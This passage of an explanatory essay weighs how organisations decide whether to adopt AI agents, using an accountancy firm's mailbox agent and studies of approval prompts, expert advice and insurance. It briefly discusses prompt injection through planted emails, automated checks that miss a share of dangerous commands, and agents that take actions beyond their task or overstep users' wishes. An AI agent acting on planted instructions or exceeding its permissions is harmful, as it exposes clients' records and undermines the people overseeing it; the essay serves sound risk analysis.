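Gordon and Loeb asked how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information. Let *v* be the chance that an attack succeeds without further protection and *L* the potential loss, which already takes the likelihood of an attack into account. The expected loss is *vL*. Spending *z* dollars lowers the chance of success from *v* to *S*(*z*), which avoids (*v* − *S*(*z*)) × *L* in expected losses. The firm should keep spending until one more dollar avoids only one dollar of expected loss.

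How much the accountancy firm should spend on protection depends on how quickly protection becomes less effective as spending rises. Suppose spending $975 would halve the firm's expected attack loss of $3,900, the next $975 would cut it to a third of the original, the next to a quarter, and so on. The first $975 saves $1,950, but the second saves only $650. The firm should stop at $975, a quarter of the expected loss, because beyond that point each extra dollar avoids less than a dollar of loss. Gordon and Loeb studied two broad families of such curves and proved that, for all of them, the best spending never exceeds 1/*e* of the expected loss, or about 37%, where *e* is the base of natural logarithms (about 2.718). For the accountancy firm, that ceiling would be about $1,435 a year.

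"The Economics of Information Security Investment" shows that a firm shouldn't always spend the most on protecting its most vulnerable information. In one of the paper's models, if an attack is certain to succeed without protection, no amount of spending lowers its chance of success, so protection is worth paying for only when information is moderately vulnerable. If attackers can nearly always mislead an AI agent, the firm may do better to keep it away from valuable records than to pay for more filters.

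The 37% ceiling doesn't always hold. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a curve relating risk to spending that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions but makes it worth spending almost 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed a condition on the curve's smoothness, the figure could come arbitrarily close to 100%. He started from the idea that some threats disappear completely once a firm spends enough, whereas Gordon and Loeb assume that no finite sum brings the risk to zero. Withdrawing a permission from an agent is closer to Willemson's case, since it can completely eliminate one kind of harm.

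Willemson also points out that nobody had shown that either family matches any real system. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) illustrates how much the choice of curve affects the result. In its example, an imaginary manufacturer spends $4 million to protect a $100 million database with a 60% chance of a breach, but less on an equally valuable one with an 80% chance, because the example assumes that spending reduces the risk faster for the second database. For agents, the effect of spending is even less certain, because a new attack can undo a filter's effect overnight.

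Gordon and Loeb's result also excludes catastrophes. They assume a risk-neutral firm, which they say is unrealistic when a loss is catastrophic, because people would rather pay the average cost than run the risk. The accountancy firm's million-dollar case is one of these, so the firm may reasonably spend more than $1,435, and it isn't irrational to give up $2,240 a year to avoid most of that risk.

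### Why people may be right to ignore security advice

Safeguards take time as well as money. Herley (2009) argues in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that users who reject security advice are often making a sound economic choice, because an attack harms only its victims while the advice takes time from everyone who follows it, every day. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up, the average loss per user is a tenth of an hour a year, or about one second a day. Any precaution that takes longer than that uses more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

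Herley applies this to the advice to read web addresses closely to spot fake sites. If users spent a minute a day on it, their time would be worth about a hundred times the total losses from such fraud. Banks also absorbed most of the direct losses, so users would mostly have been protecting the banks' money. He argues for better advice rather than better-educated users.

The accountancy firm can apply the same test to its own safeguards. If the $6,000 it gives up by keeping a person in charge of sending is all staff time at $40 an hour, the check takes 36 minutes every working day. The $3,760 it saves is worth about 23 minutes. Employees who begin to approve drafts unread are then responding to a real imbalance, which a reminder from the partners won't remove. A narrower check might remove it. If a person had to approve only replies that carry a client's document or go to a new address,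 the check might take five minutes a day and still prevent most of the serious harm.

Herley's argument is strongest for losses that are small and spread over many people. His own example is a daily task that spares a few users "a modest annual pain". The argument doesn't justify ignoring a rare loss that would close the firm. His point about who bears the loss also matters to the firm, because an employee can save her own time by skipping a check and leave the partners or clients with the risk.

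### Who may accept the risk

In US federal agencies, a senior manager called the authorising official decides whether the remaining risk is worth taking. This official must approve a system before it goes into use, and only they may accept the risk (NIST, 2021). A representative can do the rest of the official's work but can't make this decision. To avoid a conflict of interest, the system's owner can't be the authorising official.

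The official receives a security plan, a privacy plan, reports on how well the safeguards worked when assessors tested them, and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. NIST tells organisations to look for other ways to limit the damage from any risk they can't reduce directly. The official can refuse approval or attach conditions to it. An approval either expires on a set date or continues under regular monitoring.

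A ten-person firm doesn't need the paperwork, but it can still separate the roles. The partner who found the agent and wants it most shouldn't be the one to approve it. Another partner could read a page on what the agent can access, what the vendor's tests showed and which problems remain unfixed, then approve the agent for six months on condition that it only writes drafts.

The EU's AI Act instead puts the duty on the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to reduce risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, is "judged to be acceptable". The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, control those it can't eliminate, and inform the organisations that will use the system. It must also test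 the system against measures and probability thresholds it has set beforehand.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk. It also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users adequate technical information. A vendor might argue that this excludes the prompt injection risk that no design can remove, but the article also requires the overall residual risk to be acceptable, which suggests otherwise. The original proposal required "any" residual risk to be acceptable. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called this unworkable and argued for tests of reasonableness and of cost against benefit. The final text refers to "relevant" residual risk, which is somewhat less absolute. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting acceptable risk under the Act as risk that is "as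 low as reasonably practicable", which would give providers a more familiar standard.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. Systems already on the market by those dates fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities.

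Annex III includes recruitment, credit checks and education. Answering an accountancy firm's mail doesn't obviously belong there, so the partners probably can't rely on Article 9 to make the vendor justify the residual risk. If they let the same agent rank job applicants, that would change.

### Risks that fall on clients

The authorising official accepts risks on behalf of other people. NIST's *authorizing official* includes risk to individuals, other organisations and the nation in its definition, and under CSF Tools' *CA-6*, a copy of the relevant federal control, officials "explicitly accept the risk" to all of them. A public official does this within a legal mandate, but the partners of an accountancy firm have no such mandate over their clients, whose records are mainly what a misled agent would disclose.

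In the worked example, harm to clients counts only to the extent that it costs the firm money. If clients also lost an unrefunded dollar of their own for every dollar the firm loses in an attack, expected attack losses would double, and the net gain would fall to $3,700 for the sending agent and $4,970 for the drafting one. Before any allowance for ruin, the drafting agent becomes better on average once clients lose more than about 64 cents for each dollar the firm loses. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes a similar extension of Gordon and Loeb's analysis, in which the best level of spending depends on the total loss to everyone.

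Adding clients' losses to the sum doesn't settle whether the firm may expose clients to them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to adding up everyone's gains and losses, because a benefit to one person can then justify a danger to another. He presumes that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others. If that right were absolute, it would forbid ordinary activities such as driving, which endangers strangers. He therefore allows exceptions when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that also benefits the person exposed.

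By that standard, the partners can't justify the agent by their own $7,600 gain alone. They would have to show that clients gain too, perhaps through quicker answers or lower fees, and that the firm isn't putting the risk on the people least able to object. They could tell clients about the agent, offer a separate address that it doesn't read, and promise to compensate them for any loss. A line deep in the terms of business is poor evidence of consent, because few clients will read it.

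Even when the firm asks for consent properly, some people whose data is at risk won't be asked. The mailbox also holds the payroll records of clients' employees, who have no contract with the firm and will never hear of the agent. The stranger on the gym's waiting list was in the same position, with nothing to gain from Andrew's agent. The firm can protect such people only by limiting what the agent can access, which is another reason to keep payroll files away from it.

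### Insurance and its exclusions

Insurance could change the choice between the two agents. If the firm could insure against the million-dollar loss, the average payout would be 0.2% of $1 million, or $2,000 a year. An insurer must also cover its own costs, so suppose it charges $3,000. The sending agent's net gain would fall from $7,600 to $6,600, still more than the drafting agent's $5,360, and insurance would cover most of the loss that made the average misleading. The firm could pay a premium of up to $4,240 before drafting became the better choice on average.

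It is doubtful whether a small firm can buy that cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most agent risk falls under "silent coverage", meaning existing cyber and liability policies that don't mention AI and aren't priced for it. Neither the insurer nor the customer can be sure whether a claim under such a policy would succeed. Insurers are now beginning to add exclusions that remove this cover. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and so has an interest in a market for specialist policies, but other contributors come from established insurers, universities and AI laboratories.

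Insurers have good reasons to hesitate. They normally set prices from past losses, and Trout and colleagues think agents change too fast for past losses to predict future ones. Insurers also rely on their customers' losses being mostly independent. More than 80% of deployments depend on three companies' models, so one defect, or one malicious message that works on a popular model, could cause claims from thousands of firms at once. The report therefore advises insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by model suppliers' failures. The accountancy firm, which can't inspect or repair the model it uses, might find that its policy excludes exactly the event it fears.

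Trout and colleagues expect explicit cover for agents, with limits in the billions, to be possible by 2030 if insurers share incident data and agree on standards. They suggest that, until then, insurers who lack loss records base prices partly on tests of how well a customer's agent performs. The weaknesses of those tests would affect the prices, but an insurer that pays for breaches has a strong reason to find out how reliable the tests are.

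The partners can ask their insurer to confirm in writing whether the policy would pay if their own agent sent out clients' records because of instructions in a stranger's email. They should ask again at every renewal, since the insurer may add an exclusion then. If the policy would not pay, the firm bears the full million-dollar loss, and the case for the drafting agent still holds.

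## How people and organisations decide

Few people work out an expected loss before they start using a tool. Since the 1960s, researchers have studied how people weigh the risks of technologies such as cars and nuclear power, and in 2026 several groups looked at how people decide about AI agents. Most participants in the agent studies are programmers. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* suggests that few other people had taken up agents by early 2026. Applying the results to an accountancy firm, for example, therefore requires some care.

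### What people put up with and what they say they want

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on nuclear power, tried to infer from people's behaviour how much risk they tolerate. He assumed that a society arrives by trial and error at an acceptable balance between an activity's risks and its benefits, so that accident statistics show what people accept. He measured the risk of activities such as hunting and commercial flying in deaths per hour of exposure, and their benefit by what participants spent on the activity or what it added to their income. He concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose than from those imposed on them. Accepted risk also seemed to rise with about the third power of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

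Otway and Cohen, in *Revealed Preferences*, summarise the merits of the revealed-preference method and then re-examine whether Starr's numbers are valid. The numbers are open to question because valuing a car journey by what the driver spends gives a different curve from valuing it by the wages the driver earns at the other end. A deeper problem is that the method assumes people accept whatever risks they live with, when they may not know about a risk or may have no say in it.

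Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly about acceptable risk in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). The participants, 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses, judged 30 activities and technologies. Some rated the benefits and others the risks, and everyone said how much safer each item had to be, or how much riskier it could be, to be acceptable. For most items they wanted the risk to be lower. Starr's theory would predict that they saw higher risks where they saw higher benefits, but they didn't.

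The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. Starr counted deaths, while the people in Oregon also cared about whether a danger was familiar, dreadful or under their control. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, later reviewed the questionnaire approach. A questionnaire also leaves out the cost of safety, so someone can say that cars should be ten times safer without paying for a safer car. Starr's data reflect that cost, but they also reflect people's ignorance and lack of choice.

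Almost forty years later, researchers repeated the 1978 study with few changes and a more diverse group of Americans. They found almost the same ranking of risks. Dread and uncertainty still explained it, and dread now mattered more. Starr's factor of 1,000 doesn't seem to have comparable support.

*Risk Within Reason* argues that society overreacts to vivid but unlikely dangers, to new technologies whose risks are hard to estimate, and to harm caused by action rather than inaction, while it neglects risks that people choose, such as driving. By this reasoning, an organisation that has to approve an agent formally would worry too much, and a person who has installed one for herself would worry too little.

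### Liking a technology and wanting none of its risk

Large benefits often come with large risks, as with strong medicines. But Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found that the more beneficial people thought a technology was, the less risky they thought it was, and that this depended on how much they liked it. People seem to base both judgements on a general feeling about the technology.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) ran two experiments to test whether feelings explain why people who see a technology as more beneficial tend to see it as less risky. This inverse link got stronger when participants were hurried, as we would expect if people rely on feelings when they have no time to think. In the other experiment, people received information about only the risks or only the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Those who read that the benefits were high tended to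 lower their estimate of the risk, although they had read nothing about the risk. Efendić and colleagues (2022) replicated this second experiment in two larger studies, except that telling people the benefits were low made no difference.

A vendor's demonstration has the same structure as the second experiment. When the partners watch an agent clear a mailbox in ten minutes, they learn a lot about its benefits and almost nothing about the chance that a stranger misleads it, but they will probably come away thinking it is safer. They could guard against this by writing down their estimate of the risk before the demonstration.

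People also pay extra to eliminate a risk entirely. Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987) asked shoppers what they would pay for safer versions of household products such as insecticide. The shoppers offered more to cut injuries from 5 per 10,000 bottles to none than to cut them from 15 to 10, although both changes prevent the same number of injuries. Most also refused a product slightly riskier than their current one, whatever the discount. Partners who think the same way would reject an agent for adding a new risk without asking how it compares with the mistakes their staff already make.

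Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993) asked people to rank three clean-up plans for two waste sites, one causing 8 cancer cases a year and the other 4. Two of the plans prevented 6 cases, and the third prevented only 5 but made the smaller site completely safe. The third plan is the worst, but 42% of respondents ranked it above at least one of the others. Most respondents therefore didn't make the mistake, even though the question was designed to bring it out. Later experiments have found a preference for eliminating a risk completely in other settings, though its strength seems to vary with how the question is asked. Neither of these two studies appears to have had a direct replication as large as the one of Finucane's experiment.

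In the accountancy firm's worked example, ordinary errors cost $500 a year and attacks cost $3,900. A product that eliminated the errors would save $500, while one that prevented a fifth of the attack losses would save $780, but a buyer drawn to eliminating a risk entirely might choose the first. That preference is sensible when a measure really does eliminate a risk, as when software stops the agent from sending any mail. A vendor's test in which no attack succeeded does not show that the risk is zero.

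### What the developers of agents worry about

Developers choose most of an agent's safeguards before an adopter sees the product. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers at IBM, each from a different product team, who had all worked on reducing risks in agents for users. Each developer ranked five risks relevant to their product and explained the ranking, then mapped the causes, consequences and safeguards for one risk their team had tried to reduce.

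The developers mostly ranked risks by their effect on the product. Fourteen of the 35 considered whether a risk would make the agent do its task badly, 13 whether it would put users off, 12 how bad a failure would be once the agent was in use, and 11 whether it would break regulations. They gave much less attention to effects further from the product, such as lost jobs. They also gave a risk more priority when nobody yet knew how to fix it, and less when the remedy looked easy, which is reasonable as long as somebody applies the remedy.

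Developers often had reasons not to add safeguards. Twenty-two mentioned the engineering work involved, and 12 said that safeguards made the agent perform worse. Fifteen described risks that came from another team's component or that they didn't see as their job. Most of the safeguards they did use limited the agent's autonomy by making it ask permission, giving it fewer tools or fixing its steps in advance. Seventeen worried that their checks were unreliable because many of these were also language models. One developer called the disclaimer on their team's product "a crappy solution".

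Lee and colleagues studied one company and recruited people with experience of reducing risks, so developers elsewhere may be less attentive to risk. Three of the researchers who analysed the interviews worked for IBM at the time, though they developed their categories with colleagues from outside IBM. The ranking is partly reassuring for an adopter, since a vendor that fears losing customers will work on whatever makes them leave. That fear gives much less protection to people who aren't customers, such as the employees of the accountancy firm's clients.

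### Staff who don't ask

Employees often adopt AI tools without approval. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 senior people at 27 Australian water, energy and communications organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. All but one of these heavily regulated organisations reported unsanctioned use of AI, and the exception had blocked unapproved tools early. One interviewee thought that 80 or 90% of people were using AI without approval, and another admitted preparing a technical report that way.

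Staff mostly used public chatbots to draft documents, look things up and write code. The interviewees put this down to work pressure, tools everyone already had on their phones, and slow approval. In some organisations, planning and regulatory cycles took four or five years. Harm so far seemed limited, but staff had uploaded engineering drawings, commercially confidential documents and code containing personal information. At one organisation, leak-detection software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month, although an alert isn't necessarily a leak.

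None of the interviewees knew of unsanctioned agents, as opposed to unsanctioned chatbots. This is weak evidence, because managers see only what their monitoring shows them and some staff use their own devices. The interviews also ended in April 2026, when OpenClaw had been popular for only a few months.

*Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric, 2026) draws on six interviews and 14 survey responses from banks and consultancies. It also reports that staff used public language models despite restrictions. Yet eight of the 14 respondents said they rarely used AI to analyse threats, because they couldn't interpret its output or get enough assurance about it. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that an industry can be cautious about adopting AI formally while its staff use it informally.

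Pasting a report into a chatbot may well be worthwhile for an employee, who saves an hour while the employer carries most of the risk. The managers count the risk of approving a tool but overlook what staff do while they wait, which is the kind of mistake that *Risk Within Reason* describes. Many of the Australian organisations had noticed this and supplied an approved assistant, which reduced unsanctioned use without ending it. Several interviewees warned that blocking public tools pushes people onto their own phones, where the employer can't see what they do. If the accountancy firm's partners reject every agent, they should ask whether the bookkeeper already uses one.

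### Approving what an agent asks to do

Programmers have adopted agents quickly. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site that sells services to software companies and so has an interest in the subject, found 31% of developers using agents in its 2025 survey and 59% in a smaller one in April 2026. Their most common safeguard is a prompt that asks them to approve an action before the agent takes it, so much of their protection depends on whether they read the prompts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions, 53% restricted what the agent could access, and only 20% kept or checked a log of its actions.

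Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, approve almost all of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the rate at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%. These figures don't prove carelessness, because a perfect reader would approve 99% of requests if one in 100 were dangerous. The same users also reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, so they do object when they have something to judge.

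To measure attention for its August announcement, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and replace one approval prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these requests, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working in a test environment with none of their own data at risk, so they may have been less careful than at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was arguing for replacing the prompts with its automated check. The low stakes are less likely to explain the drop during a session, because the testers had as little to lose at the start as at the end.

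People describe themselves as more careful than that. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. Most respondents said they would never let an agent see sensitive data (61.7%) or their email and other personal information (58.9%), but an agent that answers the accountancy firm's mail needs access to both.

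Experienced users supervise agents differently from beginners. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They may be moving from approving each step to monitoring the agent's work and stepping in when needed. Anthropic points out that part of the change may be users adjusting a product that asks for approval of everything by default.

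Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to make people review agents' actions more closely. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. People who take more risks may hear about more incidents, but a single survey can't settle that. More than 60% were also very concerned about leaked secrets and excessive permissions. As with Starr and Fischhoff, what people say about a risk doesn't match what they tolerate.

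Careful habits in one place don't always carry over to another. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved some of its actions unread. An action such as sending a file somewhere may leave no trace in the code, so reviewing the code won't catch it. The survey data are self-reported, and Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished suspiciously fast.

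Some approval prompts don't give users enough information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

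### When people set their own rules

Standing rules ought to help, since people can think them through once, without interruption. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 Americans who don't work in software, the closest of these samples to the staff of an accountancy firm. Each participant supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were part of the task and seven went beyond it, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

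One group approved or refused every action. A second group had a model that let some actions through and referred the rest to them. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Asked every time | Model checks first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
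| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Actions beyond the task that went ahead | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

The people who wrote their own rules were the least protected. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved 66.8% of the actions they saw that went beyond the task. Some of those approvals are hardly mistakes, because most people in every group were happy for the agent to phone the airport and confirm a flight. Without that action, the approval rates are still 32% for people asked every time and 61% for those with their own rules. Yan's study doesn't establish why, but people who have set a rule may feel that they have already dealt with the risk.

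The result needs to be replicated. Nobody's money or messages were at stake, and Yan later assigned extra participants only to the third group, so the assignment wasn't fully random. The difference between people's own rules and the model check was also not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, the result is a warning for the accountancy firm, which would naturally choose "ask me first" for almost everything.

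### When approving unread is reasonable

Herley's argument that a precaution can cost more than it saves also applies to reading permission prompts. People in Yan's first group took about eight seconds per action, which costs about 9 cents at $40 an hour. If, for illustration, one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a reader who catches 13.6% of those stops one dangerous action for every 73,500 requests, at a cost of about $6,500. Checking then pays only if a dangerous action would do more damage than that on average. At the 5% that testers caught late in a session, the break-even damage is about $17,800. For a reader who caught every dangerous request at eight seconds each, it would be about $900.

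A programmer whose agent works on a copy of a project, with backups, might lose an hour's work to a bad command. Approving the agent's commands without reading them is reasonable in that case, and Wu and colleagues are right not to count it as a mistake. It is no longer reasonable when the agent can reach live data or send things out. Knowing which situation applies is hard, since the people at PocketOS thought their agent was working in a test copy.

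A careful adopter would give an agent the most freedom where mistakes do the least harm. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much freedom they gave agents, and differences between activities explained 2.1%. Most of the rest is unexplained, so individuals may still be adjusting to the task in their own ways. But for most kinds of action, the 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved it without reading it more often than the others did. That is hard to reconcile with any calculation of risk, and it is a good reason for an employer to decide centrally what an agent may do without approval.

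People also misjudge the risk of particular permissions. Salerno and colleagues found that 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access, which prevents deletions but not leaks if the agent can also send messages. People are more wary of deletion, even though a backup can often undo it.

If a check catches little, it is more sensible to replace it than just to stop reading. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the planted commands that the testers faced. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that it let through, so adding a tired human to the automated check would have raised the total from 89.0% to 89.6%. Willison agrees that constantly asking for confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the check still misses 11%. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its user's wishes. With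 so few cases, the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic concedes that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who really does review every action, and advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Human approval seems to work best when reviewers have something concrete to judge and not too much of it. The developers who looked at a line-by-line display of the agent's changes were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action, including access to secrets and personal data. For the accountancy firm's drafts, the equivalent would be a line above each message showing its recipients and which client's documents are attached.

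## Relying on a trusted adviser

The accountancy firm's partners can compare two versions of an agent on paper, but they would still be guessing at the chance that an attack succeeds. To make a better estimate, they would have to know which published attack test resembles their mailbox, which safeguards the testers left on, and whether a forgotten key on an office computer gives the agent more access than anyone intended. Few adopters know these things. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The obvious alternative is to ask someone who knows more, and this is probably the only realistic option for a firm of ten accountants.

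One adviser seldom knows everything the partners need to know. A good adviser brings technical knowledge, such as why an access key with narrow permissions restrains an agent better than a written rule does. But the partners also need someone who knows their circumstances, such as the fact that the mailbox contains payroll records, and someone who has used the tool and seen that staff stop reading its prompts after a week.

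| Adviser | Usually strong on | Often missing | Interest to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague or friend who uses agents | Experience of the tool | Knowledge of attacks | Defending a choice they have already made |
| In-house security team | The organisation's systems and data | Time with a new product | Blame for a breach, but none for a lost benefit |
| Paid consultant | Technical knowledge | The adopter's daily work | Further fees, or a vendor's commission |
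| Outside auditor | Checking against a written standard | Whatever the standard leaves out | Fees from the company under audit |

A firm can consult both a fellow accountant who has run the agent for six months and a consultant who spends two days attacking it. Together they would cover much of what the partners don't know. They can estimate the residual risk, but only the partners can decide whether it is within their tolerance and accept it.

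### Believing what one cannot check

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) describes a layperson who believes an expert because she has good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons. Suppose a consultant tells the partners that the agent can't open the payroll folder. They know that he has done this work for years and spent a day testing the permissions. In Hardwig's view, these facts are evidence that the consultant has good reasons for his claim, but they are not evidence about the folder itself.

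He still thinks the partners' belief is rational, and that thinking for themselves would often be less rational. If they read up on agents for a weekend and overruled the consultant, they would probably replace a tested opinion with a cruder one. Asking a second specialist about the consultant can help, but they would then be relying on another expert. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects the claim that the layperson has no evidence for what she believes. On either view, the partners' confidence in the consultant's claim rests on their grounds for trusting the consultant.

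Hardwig leaves open what to do when experts disagree, which he calls an "often excruciating" practical problem. Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how someone who remains a novice can justifiably trust one expert over a rival. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

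If one adviser tells the partners the agent is safe enough to send replies and another tells them it isn't, the two may still agree about the risk. "Safe enough" combines an estimate of risk with a tolerance for it, so they may differ only in how cautious they are. The partners should therefore ask both a factual question, such as whether they expect more than about 3.3% of attacks to succeed. Above that rate, the drafting agent became the better choice in the worked example.

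The partners can't judge most of what the advisers tell them, but they can notice who answers objections. Suppose the optimist cites a test in which no attack succeeded, and the pessimist replies that the testers reused attacks developed against an older model. If the optimist has no answer, the partners have some reason to trust the pessimist more, even though they can't assess the test themselves. Goldman calls this kind of evidence delicate, since a polished speaker can look better informed than he is. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts who aren't good at debating. A vendor's sales staff are likely to be well prepared, since they have this conversation every week.

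**Agreement.** Goldman shows with probability theory that a second expert's agreement counts for nothing if she would have agreed anyway. Let X and Y stand for two advisers each calling the agent safe enough. The evidence for their claim is the ratio

P(X and Y | safe) / P(X and Y | unsafe) = [P(X | safe) / P(X | unsafe)] × [P(Y | X, safe) / P(Y | X, unsafe)].

Suppose each adviser approves 90% of safe agents and 30% of unsafe ones. X's approval then triples the odds that the agent is safe, which raises the partners' confidence from 50% to 75%. If Y tested the agent independently, her approval triples the odds again and raises their confidence to 90%. If she only repeats what X wrote, she would approve whether X was right or wrong, so the partners should stay at 75%, even if a hundred others repeat it too.

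**Appraisals and credentials.** Goldman also counts degrees, accreditations and ratings by other experts as forms of agreement, because they record that established specialists were satisfied. Many security qualifications predate AI agents, so a certificate in network security may be weak evidence that an adviser understands prompt injection. The partners might learn more by asking several security specialists whom they would consult about agents.

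An adviser's interests can bias their advice. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations but 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Vendors' studies of their own agents deserve similar caution. A security manager who would be blamed for a leak but gets no credit for saved time may be biased in the other direction, towards refusing an agent.

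Goldman suggests that an expert's track record may be the novice's best source of evidence, because some claims that only experts can assess today will be easy to check later. For example, anyone in the right place can see whether an astronomer's predicted eclipse occurs. An adviser's approval of an agent is harder to check this way. If an adviser has approved ten agents and each had a 2% chance of a serious failure in a year, the chance that none has one is 82%. If each had a 10% chance, it is still 35%. A clean record over ten approvals is therefore only weak evidence of good judgement.

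Other predictions are easier to check. An adviser who warns that a planted email can make the agent send out a client's record can demonstrate it with an invented client. If the adviser expects about two misfiled invoices a week, the partners can soon check that by counting them. The partners should give more weight to an adviser's record on such predictions than to a list of satisfied customers.

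Levy accepts that people use criteria like Goldman's but thinks these criteria can only extend trust that people already have. For instance, telling whether experts defer to one another too much requires knowing how much deference is normal in their field, which itself takes expertise. Someone who begins by trusting the wrong people may consult them about whom else to trust. This is a serious objection for a novice with no reliable contact. The partners are better placed, since government bodies such as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre publish advice on agents but don't sell agents.

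### How much weight people give to advice

Finding a good adviser helps only if the adopter listens. Psychologists study this with judge–adviser experiments, in which a person (the "judge") estimates a quantity, sees an adviser's estimate and may then revise their own. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate),

so 0 means that the judge ignored the advice and 1 means that they adopted it. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 sets of data from 17,296 people and found an average weight of 39%. The usual benchmark is 50%, because averaging two equally good, independent estimates cancels part of the error in each. Their checks for unpublished studies suggest that the true average may be lower still.

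Giving advice slightly too little weight can change a decision. If the partners think 2% of attacks would succeed and a consultant estimates 10%, giving the advice a weight of 39% raises their estimate to 5.1%. At that rate, the sending agent in the worked example still makes a small gain. Weighting the two estimates equally gives 6%, at which the sending agent loses money. The drafting agent is better at either figure, but partners considering only the sending agent would adopt it at 5.1% and reject it at 6%. They should probably give the advice more than 50% of the weight anyway, since a specialist's estimate is likely to be better than theirs.

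People also respond to advice in different ways, which the average doesn't show. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed more than 100,000 judgements from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people more often rejected the advice outright, and they seldom adopted it completely.

People rely more on advice when they believe the adviser is good. Bailey and colleagues found that people gave advice an average weight of 48% when the description of the adviser suggested high quality, 37% when it was neutral and 32% when it suggested low quality. The advice's actual accuracy didn't independently predict how much people used it, although the researchers could score accuracy for only about a third of the results. A confident consultant with a good website may therefore get more weight than he deserves.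 When people knew nothing in particular about the adviser, they also relied on advice more for uncertain or subjective questions (55%) than for questions with a definite answer (35%). Whether an agent is safe is a very uncertain question, so the partners may rely heavily on whoever advises them first.

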